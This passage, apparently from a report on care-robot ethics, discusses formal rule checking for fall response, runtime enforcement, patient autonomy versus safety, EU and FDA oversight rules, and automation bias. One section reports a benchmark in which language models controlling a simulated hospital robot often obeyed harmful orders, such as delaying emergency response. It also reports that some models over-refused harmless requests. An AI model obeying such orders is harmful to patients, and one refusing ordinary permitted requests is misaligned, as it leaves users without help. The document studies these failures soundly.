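A robot can also break a sound rule. To look for such cases, Calinescu and colleagues compare a model of the robot's behaviour with the rules. Their example is a design whose engineers have accidentally given the robot's current task priority over emergencies. The model checker produces a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the robot breaks the original fall rule:

| Minutes after the fall | What happens |
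|---|---|
| 0 | The person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | It checks that the person assents, then calls for help |

The robot detects the fall, obtains assent and makes the call, but a minute too late. Ordinary tests might not reveal the delay, because someone would have to stage a fall at the right point in a cooking task. Model checking explores such combinations automatically. The engineers would then have to redesign the robot to drop a non-critical task soon enough.

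This check applies only to the model. Existing tools can turn the model into code, which reduces the risk of programming errors, but a verified model can still run on a robot whose microphone has failed. The model may also leave out something that takes time, such as moving around a chair to reach the person.

### What the repaired rule still allows

Suppose a woman falls, says "don't call anyone", and loses consciousness two minutes later. Under the formal definitions that Feng and colleagues use, the repaired rule bans the robot from calling for one minute and requires nothing afterwards. The normal duty to call within four minutes does not return, because the exception replaced it. Once she is unconscious, the robot could call straight away or do nothing for hours and comply with the rule either way.

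The robot also has no duty to check on her again. Under the same definitions, only her responsiveness when the robot detected her on the floor matters, so fainting later makes no difference unless the software reports her on the floor again. This timing is a problem even for the first check, because a robot that has only just found someone has not yet had a chance to ask her anything. The trigger should probably be the end of the responsiveness test, with a separate time limit for starting the test.

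A further rule could deal with the fainting: "when ResponseLost then CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute". The robot would have to repeat its question every minute or two to detect the loss of response. The new rule would not clash with the ban, because anyone who stops responding after the fall does so less than a minute before the ban ends or after it has ended, so the robot can still call in time. If the woman stays alert and keeps refusing, a time limit cannot resolve the conflict between her wishes and her safety.

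The repair also works only if the robot judges responsiveness correctly. If it mistakes a voice on the radio for a reply, it will treat an unconscious woman as someone who has responded without agreeing, and the ban will apply. If it fails to hear a clear refusal, it will call against her wishes.

Under the earlier invented figures, wrongly detecting a reply does far more harm than missing one. Of every 100 people the robot finds on the floor, 24 are badly hurt and silent, and 63 are not badly hurt and answer. Suppose all 63 decline help, and the robot never calls for help once someone forbids it. If it wrongly detects a reply from 5% of the 24, it misses about 1.2 necessary calls, which does 60 units of harm at 50 units each. If it misses the replies of 5% of the 63, it makes about three needless calls, which does about 3 units of harm. Designers should therefore require strong evidence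 before the software counts someone as responsive.

Another problem is that "not humanAssents" counts a failure to agree as a refusal. A woman who groans or asks "where am I?" is responsive and has not assented, so the repaired rule blocks the call. Changing the exception to "unless humanRefuses" would be safer. The robot would then call for anyone who had not refused, including an unconscious person, without needing a separate measure of responsiveness. It would still have to recognise a refusal correctly, and someone with a head injury might refuse without having the capacity to decide.

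The repair can also be lost when the written rule is turned into software. Calinescu and colleagues describe a run-time guardrail, software that blocks forbidden actions while the robot is working. They say it corresponds to the repaired rule, but in their description it prevents the emergency call unless the person assents, with an exception for higher-priority events such as a smoke alarm. The description omits the test for responsiveness and the one-minute limit. A programmer who followed it would build a robot that again fails to call for help when a person is unconscious.

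This may only be loose wording, but it shows how a fault can return after a successful check. The description also gives the smoke alarm a priority that is not in the written rules. Developers can reduce the risk by generating the guardrail directly from the checked rule and by testing the finished robot with someone who lies still and says nothing.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

De Sanctis and colleagues built a system called SLEEC@run.time, which applies the rules while a robot is working. It is separate from the robot's main program and repeats three steps:

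1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules. For example, a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm for exercise.
2. An enforcer works out which rules apply and what they require.
3. An executor turns the requirements into tasks, which override what the robot had planned.

Developers can change the rules without rewriting the robot's main program, even while the robot is running. This would be useful if a patient withdrew her consent to something or moved to a ward with different procedures.

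De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system in 750 simulated situations with random combinations of conditions. It selected the required action every time. The robot received its instruction an average of 76 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that time.

Evaluation slows down as rule sets grow. In tests with artificial sets, evaluation time increased roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would roughly quadruple it. This should rarely matter in practice. Evaluation took about 15 milliseconds for a set about the size of a 39-rule set published for a self-driving car.

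The perfect score shows that the system follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. None of the nine rules mentions a fall, and if a patient felt chest pain after completing her exercises, showing her the next one would count as correct. Four experts reviewed the rules and suggested improvements, but all were academics in computing who had published on SLEEC rules.

The tests also leave out much of what happens on a real robot. They used a small wheeled robot in place of the care robot, and software simulated its sensor readings. The developers demonstrated one rule on a humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet enforce time limits, which make up much of the ALMI fall rule.

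The 76 milliseconds also do not include the time the robot needs to stop what it is doing. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that a robot must be in a stable state before it can safely change its behaviour. If it is carrying a pan of boiling water when someone falls, it has to put the pan down first, which will take far longer than selecting a rule.

### Conditions that are a matter of degree

In the rules so far, every condition is either true or false, but people can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, which gives a condition a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

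For the curtain rule, the user sets a value for each kind of clothing and a threshold for being dressed. In the paper's example, a top is worth 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a dress 1, and the threshold is 0.8. A patient wearing a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, but a T-shirt alone is not enough. Several pairs of socks count only once. Two patients can therefore use the same rule with different standards of modesty.

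The system estimates distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It compares the readings with a table of rules, each of which points to low (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8) distress. It then takes a weighted average:

distress = sum of (level × weight) / sum of weights

Each rule's weight measures how well the readings fit it. If the rules for medium distress have a total weight of 0.55 and those for high distress 0.45, the result is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold at 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains although the user is undressed. It would treat her as highly distressed even though her readings fit medium distress better.

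The paper presents the method as a worked example and reports no tests with users. Vital signs are doubtful evidence of distress, since a fever can raise a calm patient's heart rate and some heart drugs slow a frightened patient's. Asking the patient would often be better. The thresholds still produce abrupt changes, because the curtains stay closed at a score of 0.59 and open at 0.61.

A fuzzy score for degrees of responsiveness might help with the person on the floor, who may be drowsy rather than fully awake or unconscious. But such a score is not a probability, as Assadi and Inverardi stress. A score of 0.6 might mean that she is fairly responsive, not that there is a 60% chance that she can respond. The earlier formula for when to call uses the probability that she is badly hurt, so before using the score there, designers would have to measure how often people with each score turned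 out to be badly hurt.

### Situations the rules do not cover

Every rule so far depends on someone having foreseen the situation. The person on the floor may be repairing a pipe under the sink, may be a visitor the robot has never met, or may already be on the phone to an ambulance. Designers can add an exception for each case, but each one may create new conflicts, and the list will never be complete. Calinescu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Alan Turing's argument that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable situation.

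They accept that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient. In future work, they want to search systematically for exceptions, develop ways for the people affected to agree on which values take priority, and set formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. They also want robots to adapt their rules to individual users after deployment without losing the guarantees that the earlier checks provided. If the people involved cannot agree, or the robot cannot acquire an ability that the rules require, they would cancel the project and count that as a good outcome.

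De Sanctis and colleagues treat a robot's behaviour as acceptable when no rule applies, on the assumption that the rule set is complete. That is reasonable for a team deciding whether to release a robot, but it does not help a robot already at work in a kitchen. If the set is incomplete, the robot carries on with its task, which may be the wrong thing to do beside someone on the floor. A general rule could instead require the robot to pause any non-critical task and contact a person whenever it finds someone in a situation that no other rule covers. That rule would need a time limit and another action in case nobody answers.

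## When a patient's wish conflicts with the patient's safety

A patient who answers clearly may still ask for something that could harm him. He may refuse a medicine, ask for whisky, decline help after a fall, or want to steer a robot arm himself when its software would steer more safely. Designers have to decide whether the machine should do as he asks. Better sensors do not resolve these conflicts, because the machine has already interpreted his request correctly.

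### Four positions on a refused dose

Suppose a 74-year-old man takes a blood thinner every evening to prevent strokes. Tonight his home-care robot brings the tablet, and he says, "No thanks, they give me bruises."

| Position | What the robot does next |
|---|---|
| A refusal by a person with capacity is final | Puts the tablet away |
| The machine may persuade but not decide | Explains what the tablet is for, asks about the bruises, then accepts his answer |
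| The machine may override him above a set level of harm | Compares the risk of a stroke with a limit, and acts against his wish if the risk is higher |
| The machine should report to a carer | Tells his daughter, a nurse or a pharmacist |

The main argument for treating the patient's refusal as final is that it is his body. He has to live with the bruises as well as the risk of a stroke, and only he knows how much each bothers him. A doctor may not force treatment on an adult with capacity, even to save his life, and it would be odd to give a kitchen robot more power than a doctor. A robot's mistakes also recur in every home that has the same software. But some refusals rest on an error. If he wrongly believes he took the tablet an hour ago, putting it away does not give him what he wants. Treating his refusal as final also assumes he has capacity, which a robot is poorly equipped to judge.

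Persuasion can correct such errors and still leave the decision to him. He may not know that the tablet prevents strokes, or that a doctor could look into the bruising. But a machine can repeat its prompts indefinitely. A tenth reminder contains no new information, and "your daughter will be so upset" works through guilt. Too many prompts can also make the patient less safe. Menon points out in *Considering human/machine interactions* that an assistive robot usually relies on the user to complete the safety task, such as swallowing the tablet or turning off the oven. A user who finds the robot irritating may ignore it or switch it off. A patient annoyed by reminders about vitamins, for example, may then ignore one about the blood thinner. Menon suggests that a robot losing the user's goodwill should delay or drop its less important prompts.

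Supporters of an override can reply that a stroke, unlike a bad mood, is permanent. Designers could publish the limit in advance so that it surprises nobody. But its effect depends on how they count the harm. Suppose that a year without the drug adds 3 percentage points to his risk of a stroke, and that each missed tablet adds an equal share. One missed tablet then adds 3/365, or about 0.008 percentage points, which is roughly 1 in 12,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, a robot that judges each dose separately will never override him. A robot that adds up the missed doses will accept his first 12 refusals and override the 13th, although his reason has not changed.

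An override would also be hard to carry out, since the robot would have to use force or hide the tablet in his food. An insulin pump could give a refused dose without a struggle, but the override would be no more justified. The case for overriding is much stronger if the patient lacks capacity or is endangering someone else.

If the robot reports the refusal, people can decide what to do. A nurse could find out whether the patient understands the risk, and a pharmacist could check whether his bruises mean that his dose is too high. But reporting also reduces his privacy. His daughter can now bring up a decision he made at home, and she may learn about an illness he had not mentioned to her. If he expects the robot to report every refusal, he may accept the tablet and secretly throw it away, and the robot will record a dose he never took.

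How much privacy he loses depends on who receives the report and what it contains. Telling his pharmacist that he has missed three doses reveals less than sending his daughter a recording. The robot could agree on both with him during setup and warn him before it sends anything, so he has a chance to ring the pharmacist himself.

The tablet should probably explain once, accept the patient's answer, and report only under the terms he agreed to. If he seems confused, it should contact someone who can assess him.

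### Alcohol, falls and robot arms

The same positions work out differently when the patient wants something other than to be left alone.

A robot can override a patient's wish without touching her, by refusing to fetch a drink. A man who can walk to the cupboard can still get his own whisky, but a woman who cannot leave her chair may have no other way to get it. Refusing is not always the safer choice, because a person who is physically dependent on alcohol can have seizures after stopping suddenly. A plan that she and her doctor agree on beforehand would be better than a rule that the robot never serves alcohol.

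After a fall, reporting to a carer may be what the person has refused, so it is no longer a mild compromise. The robot can still look for something she will accept, such as a call to her sister or help getting into a chair. It also has more reason to ask again than it does after a refused blood thinner tablet, because a head injury can get worse within minutes, while one missed dose usually matters little.

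When a patient wants to steer a robot arm herself, designers can often let her do so safely by limiting the arm's speed and force near her face and letting her choose its path. The same limits would apply when the robot's own software steers, so they are not a judgment of her competence. If the worst likely result is soup on her blouse, she should be free to risk it. Moving a pan of hot oil past her carer is different because the carer could get burned.

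### A robot that learned from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, developed a method for deciding case by case whether a patient's wish or safety should take priority. It builds on the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of prima facie duties, obligations that a stronger obligation can outweigh.

They began with a health worker whose patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, an article by the Andersons, describes how they used machine learning to derive a principle from cases in which experts in ethics have clear intuitions. The method works as follows:

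1. Score each action on three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. The scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.
2. Subtract the scores for accepting the refusal from the scores for trying again.
3. Record which action the ethicists consider right.
4. Have a program search for a rule that gives the ethicists' answer in every training case.

In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. The scores below are illustrative but use the Andersons' scale.

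| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Do good | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

Trying again scores −1 for autonomy because the Andersons regard it as a minimal violation. They allowed no action to score −2 on this duty because they would not force treatment on a patient. Accepting the refusal scores +1 instead of +2 because the patient's fear makes his decision less than fully autonomous.

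The program learned that the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The worker should therefore try again with the frightened man. Suppose instead that he understands the infection and refuses because of a lifelong religious belief. Accepting now scores +2 for autonomy, the autonomy difference becomes −3, and the worker should accept his decision. The learned rule therefore protects a fully autonomous refusal, whereas adding the differences with equal weight would give 4 + 4 − 3 = 5, which still favours trying again.

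The Andersons later applied the method to Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to notify an overseer, such as a doctor. The robot has to consider time, because a missed dose may do no harm for several hours. Suppose the full harm scores 2 and takes eight hours to develop, the score rises evenly, and the robot notifies the doctor when it reaches 1. Then

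time before notifying = hours to full harm × notification level / full harm

which is 8 × 1 / 2 = 4 hours. If missing a painkiller does no harm beyond the pain, its score never reaches 1. GlobalSpec, a trade publisher, describes the intended behaviour in similar terms. The robot should back off if a patient refuses a painkiller, but it may insist or report the refusal if the patient would be at serious risk.

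A more recent version chooses among six actions: charging its battery, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying an overseer and looking for a task. It scores each action on seven duties. In one example, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, and the robot reminds the patient. For respecting autonomy, warning scores −1 and notifying scores −2, so in this example telling someone else counts as a more serious intrusion than warning the patient. Privacy is not one of the seven duties, so a message to a doctor and a message to a talkative neighbour could get the same score.

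The method's main attraction is that people can inspect the rule. In Scientific American, the Andersons argue that a robot with ethical principles can apply them to situations nobody foresaw and can cite them when someone asks it to justify its behaviour. The man with the bruises could learn that the robot rang the clinic because the estimated harm had reached a certain level, and he could dispute the estimate.

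The rule is only as reliable as the scores, and assigning them requires most of the difficult judgments. The outcome of the antibiotic case depends on whether the patient's refusal gets +1 or +2 for autonomy, and somebody has to judge his state of mind to choose the number. The scale is also so coarse that a month in hospital and death could both count as −2.

Another weakness of learning from clear cases, such as that of the man with the irrational fear, is that designers most need help with cases on which ethicists disagree. The program can extend the agreed answers to a disputed case, but that does not show that the answer is right. The judgments also come from ethicists, not from the patients who will live with the robot. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses an alternative in which the robot is a "moral avatar" that acts on its user's own moral values. This would suit a man who has always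 put comfort before a longer life. It is harder to apply to a woman who asks for whisky every evening and asks the robot every morning not to bring it.

### What patients and others want

The people around a patient may want a robot to be more insistent than the patient does. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a planned nursing-home robot that would remind residents about therapy sessions and walk them there. They recruited five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders for interviews of 30 to 45 minutes and two focus groups. For each of the robot's tasks, interviewees picked the three most important values from 14 cards.

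Every group thought the robot should ultimately accept a resident's refusal to attend therapy. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders, but not residents, stressed that it should first try to motivate the resident. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, but doubted that a robot could tell whether a resident was wavering or could not be persuaded.

Five residents are too few to give more than a hint about what patients want. They did not call for persuasion, but that does not show they would object to it. The refusal concerned a therapy session, so people might want more insistence when a patient refuses a heart drug. Zhong and Schmiedel cite earlier focus groups in which older people and their carers put autonomy above other values except where safety was at risk. One caregiver they interviewed made the same exception for residents who want to walk back to their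 rooms alone but cannot judge the danger.

The interviews also suggest that a robot could lose a resident's trust by reporting what he tells it. One resident said he trusted the robot because anything he told it would remain confidential. A few caregivers, therapists and relatives would let it use personal information, such as progress in therapy, to motivate a resident, but another caregiver warned against misusing health information. In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel cite, researchers asked caregivers and medical staff about a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. The medical staff were more concerned about respecting the older person's request to stop filming, while the caregivers thought they needed the observation to do their job. The researchers' solution was software that analyses the position of a person's joints without storing the camera data. Similarly, a medicine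 robot could intrude less by counting missed doses without recording the conversation.

Opinions also depend on who owns the robot. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, with 325 responses. One scenario described Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has told her to stop drinking. Another described Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who has had a stroke and asks for junk food. In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but less than half said so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who thought a robot owned by the patient should always obey said a robot owned by someone else should never obey.

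When respondents were asked directly whether ownership should matter, they were evenly split. In their earlier answers, they may have been reacting to the details of the scenarios without endorsing the general principle. If designers followed those earlier answers, a woman who could afford a robot would have more say over what she drinks than one who had borrowed hers from a hospital. That seems hard to justify, since the whisky does the same damage to both. The poll is also weak evidence of patients' wishes because the respondents chose to take part and were judging fictional people. One respondent suggested a compromise in which the robot refuses once or twice, with caring words, and then obeys. This is close to what the nursing-home staff wanted.

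There is less evidence on how much control people want over an assistive robot. A University of Washington student project, *Agency Dashboard for Robotic Manipulation via Vision-Language-Action Models*, summarises two studies of people's sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of what happens. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, people felt most in control when they operated a household robot themselves. They felt less in control when the robot acted alone but followed a program they had written, and much less when it was fully autonomous and someone else had programmed it. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* found that more automation can improve performance but often reduces the sense of agency.

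These results suggest that people can hand over the movements and still feel mostly in control if they set the instructions. A woman who cannot steer a fork accurately could still choose the order of her food, set the pace and decide when to stop. The students designed screens that let a user see and change the robot's plan, partly because Henry Evans, a disabled man whose experience informed the project, had asked for more control and transparency. They did not have time to test the design with him.

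Feeding robots may be an exception to the preference for direct control. Most volunteers without impairments liked the bite-timing system of Padmanabha and colleagues, which needs no deliberate signal, but people who depend on a feeding robot every day might choose differently.

### Autonomy that depends on other people

The four positions cover only the patient and the machine. Supporters of relational autonomy object that people make and carry out decisions with the help of others, so respecting a patient's autonomy involves more than not interfering.

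Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026), in *Relational autonomy with robots*, studied a feeding robot in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. The nine patients were aged 52 to 86 and had severe difficulty moving their upper bodies, but did not have dementia. Each ate five snacks with the robot. Three patients controlled it with a button, three by looking at it and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also talked to them.

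The researchers saw no difference between the versions in how patients experienced the feeding or how well it went. With three patients per version, they could have missed any difference that wasn't very large. None of the patients coughed, vomited or inhaled food.

The patients said the robot supported their autonomy and well-being, although it gave them few choices. They had to eat a dairy dessert, and at first only fat-free yogurt stayed on the spoon. Setting up the robot took about 20 minutes, and occasionally 45. Eating half to three-quarters of a yogurt took at least ten more minutes, and some patients were too tired to finish.

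Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute the positive reports to what happened around the robot. Staff paid the patients more attention, relatives visited or made video calls to see the machine, and patients liked being part of something new. An 86-year-old woman said that eating without help was better than anything else. When the researchers asked whether she wanted to continue with the robot, she said yes, with all the people who came with it.

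Her answer is a good reason not to judge a feeding robot only by how many decisions it lets the patient make. It is weaker evidence that the robot increased her autonomy, since she may just have enjoyed the company. Vallès-Peris and colleagues acknowledge that people often respond positively to being studied. The visits may stop once the robot is no longer a novelty, leaving the patient to eat alone with a robot that feeds her slowly.

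A relational approach would start with why the man is refusing his tablet. The robot could offer to ring his pharmacist about the bruises, or ask whether he would like to talk it over with his daughter. This could give him better options than taking the tablet or winning an argument. But his family can also pressure him, so he should choose whom the robot involves.

### When the robot obeys too readily

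A robot built to follow people's wishes also has to recognise instructions it should refuse. This is becoming more important as developers use large language models to choose a robot's actions. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 language models that controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room. The room contained three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. Nakao and Takemoto assumed that it would carry out each one correctly.

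The instructions covered nine kinds of harm, with 30 instructions for each. They included pushing a patient out of bed, giving one patient another's medicine, ignoring an emergency alarm, stealing controlled drugs and showing a patient's records on the television. Language models wrote the instructions, and another model confirmed that each one broke at least one of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. A different model, GPT-5.4, judged the responses.

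On average, the models' responses broke the principles in 54.4% of cases. The safest model did so in 6.3% (17 of the 270) and the least safe in 98.1%. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models, which companies run on their own servers, and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Larger and newer open-weight models tended to be safer.

The models were generally better at refusing orders to steal or to destroy equipment than orders to delay an emergency response or change a device's settings. Nakao and Takemoto suggest that the second kind of order looks more like ordinary clinical work. These orders are also among the most dangerous for patients.

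Specialist medical training did not reliably make models safer. In 14 comparisons between a medical model and the general model it was based on, the medical model was safer in seven. When the instructions given to the 17 models with violation rates above 80% included a reminder to behave responsibly, their average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%.

A robot could get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote each instruction as a harmless request. The models refused 11.9% of these on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Across all models, those that refused more harmful instructions did not generally refuse more harmless ones, but within the Claude and Gemini families, the safer models tended to. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused 33.5% of the harmless requests. One small medical model went from refusing 7.0% of them to 96.3% after the researchers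 added the reminder, which would make it useless as an attendant.

A hospital that wants to keep patients' information from outside companies may have to run an open-weight model on its own computers, and in the test those models obeyed harmful instructions far more often. The results are limited because the test took place in simulation, used related models to write and judge the material, and switched off extended reasoning in nearly all the models. The researchers checked 45 of the judgments themselves and found them broadly reasonable. The newest models tested dated from April 2026.

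None of the nine categories covers a patient who wants to take a risk with his own health, so the benchmark does not show how these models would respond to the man who refuses his tablet. Training a model to refuse anything that sounds medically harmful could make it worse at respecting his decision. A useful extension would vary who makes the same request. If the patient says "Leave the tablet in the box", he is refusing it, but if a visitor says it, the robot should check with the patient.

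## Human approval in law and in practice

Regulators and designers often rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. For example, a surgeon watches a robot mill bone, a nurse confirms a dose, or a call-centre operator decides whether someone lying on the kitchen floor needs an ambulance. This protects the patient only if the person checking notices the mistake, has time to react and is willing to override the machine. European law requires designers to make such oversight possible, but experiments suggest that clinicians still fail to catch many errors.

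### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI in medical devices that need safety certification from an outside body. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
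- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

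Under the safe-state condition, a ventilator's stop button should not simply cut the power. It could switch the machine to a simple, fixed breathing pattern and call a nurse.

Manufacturers do not have to meet these duties yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

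Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum time for the overseer to react, limit how many machines one person may oversee, or require anyone to measure how many errors the overseer catches. A hospital that put one nurse in charge of 30 robots might still breach its duty under the Act to support her.

### What the FDA has proposed

In September 2026, the FDA published 50 pages of draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before selling a surgical robot. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that it covers delays in the system, control of the instruments and training, among other topics. The guidance applies only to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, it excludes autonomous robots and those whose surgeon works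 from outside the operating room, although the FDA thinks some of its advice may be relevant to them.

The draft therefore does not settle which actions a surgeon must approve when a robot can act by itself. FDA has scheduled a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated devices for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) invites patients, manufacturers and clinicians to share their experiences. The topics include basic terminology, so the rules are still at an early stage. Development is further along, and Medmarc notes that another US health agency has announced up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

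An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 covers autonomy more directly, though it applies only to devices that use generative AI and doesn't commit the agency to anything. It proposes judging risk by both how independently the device acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. A device that acts under continuous clinician supervision would count as less independent than one that acts alone, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* gives prescribing medication as an example of fully autonomous action.

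The paper also considers who checks the output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether it is reliable. The same software might therefore be riskier at home than in a clinic. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would make it more important for someone to detect errors in everyday use.

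### Four forms of oversight

Human oversight can mean several different jobs, and they leave the overseer very different amounts of time.

| Form of oversight | Time the person has | What she must notice | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | As long as the patient can safely wait | That the proposed action is wrong | The machine does not act |
| Veto during a time window | The length of the window | The warning, and that the action is wrong | The machine acts |
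| Supervision with a stop button | From the first sign of trouble until the harm, sometimes under a second | A mistake in progress | The machine carries on |
| Review afterwards | Hours or weeks | A wrong decision in the records, or a pattern of them | The decision stands |

The last column is a good guide to which form to use. Suppose a home-care robot finds someone silent on the floor and must get a call-centre operator's approval before it rings for an ambulance. If the operator is busy, no ambulance comes. It would be safer for the robot to announce that it will ring in one minute unless the operator cancels the call. A robot about to give a sedative should withhold the dose if the operator doesn't reply, because the patient can usually wait.

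A veto also requires the warning to reach someone, and wearers of the defibrillator described earlier sometimes slept through its alarm.

With a stop button, the time available depends on how fast the machine moves. Suppose a surgical instrument is heading for an artery 20 millimetres away. The surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice and press the button, and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. Then

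highest safe speed = distance / (reaction time + stopping time)

which is 20 / 2 = 10 millimetres a second. If the surgeon has watched the robot work perfectly for an hour and now takes 3.5 seconds to react, the limit falls to 5 millimetres a second.

Designers can combine the forms. *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) describes a small robot that would find its own way through the uterus to remove a polyp or block the fallopian tubes. A physician would have to approve each irreversible step, such as cutting tissue or placing an implant. For everything else, she would watch a live image and could pause, redirect, abort or retrieve the robot. This division makes sense because she can correct a navigation error after it happens, but she can't undo a cut. However, her commands would travel over a wireless link,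 so the robot would also need a safe action to take if the link failed. The robot is only a concept, which ten experts reviewed on paper.

Another approach is to match the form of oversight to the task. *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* (Kim, 2026) sorts a nursing robot's work into four zones. The robot could move supplies independently, but a nurse would confirm a delivery to a particular patient's room. It could give physical help, such as turning a patient in bed, only after passing a series of tests. It could never give medication or make independent clinical decisions. Kim presents this as a hypothesis and has not tested it on a ward.

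### Whether approvers catch errors

All of these arrangements depend on people recognising a bad decision when they see one. The study by Jabbour and colleagues described earlier gives reason to doubt that they will, because clinicians missed more needed treatments when an AI system showed them wrong predictions than when they worked alone.

Training may not stop physicians from relying on wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For one group, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice for three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other group.

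The trial was small, used cases on paper, and had no group working without AI. It cannot show whether the physicians would have done better alone, or whether untrained physicians would have done worse. But it suggests that being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, is not enough to prevent it.

Errors are also rare, which makes them harder for approvers to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Checking prescriptions is a different task, but a clinician who rarely finds an error may similarly come to expect that everything is fine.

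As a machine improves, its remaining errors can therefore become harder to catch, though it may still be safer overall. If it is wrong 10% of the time and the approver misses 16% of its errors, as the volunteers did at that frequency, 1.6% of its decisions are uncaught errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time and the approver misses 30% of its errors, the figure falls to 0.3%. But that improvement comes from the machine, and a safety case that relied on the approver to catch nearly every error would be wrong.

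### Too many alarms and too much trust

An overseer also has to keep paying attention. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less, or more slowly, after many false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded a month of alarms in five intensive care units and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked by hand, 89% were false.

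These figures come from one American hospital more than a decade ago, and monitors have changed since. But a robot that asks for help too often could cause the same problem. Kim warns that a robot could move around a ward well and still fail because it tires nurses with unnecessary requests.

Suppose a call centre oversees 500 home-care robots. Each robot sends one request a week, and one request in 100 involves a real emergency. The operators handle about 71 requests a day and see an emergency roughly every day and a half. If they missed 30% of the emergencies, as the volunteers did with rare tools, they would miss one about every five days.

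People can also trust a robot after watching it fail. *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics* (Borenstein, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes an experiment in which a mobile robot led people to a meeting room, in some cases after a detour into the wrong room. The researchers then staged an emergency, and people followed the robot despite its poor guidance. Robinette and colleagues, who ran the experiment in 2016, reported that all 26 participants in the main test followed it. Many said they thought the robot knew more than they did or could not fail.

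Some participants may have suspected that the emergency was not real, which would make following the robot seem harmless. But in earlier versions of the experiment, run on a computer screen, most people who had seen the robot make a mistake chose not to follow it. People's behavior in a simulation, or their account of what they would do, may therefore not reliably predict how closely they would check a real machine.

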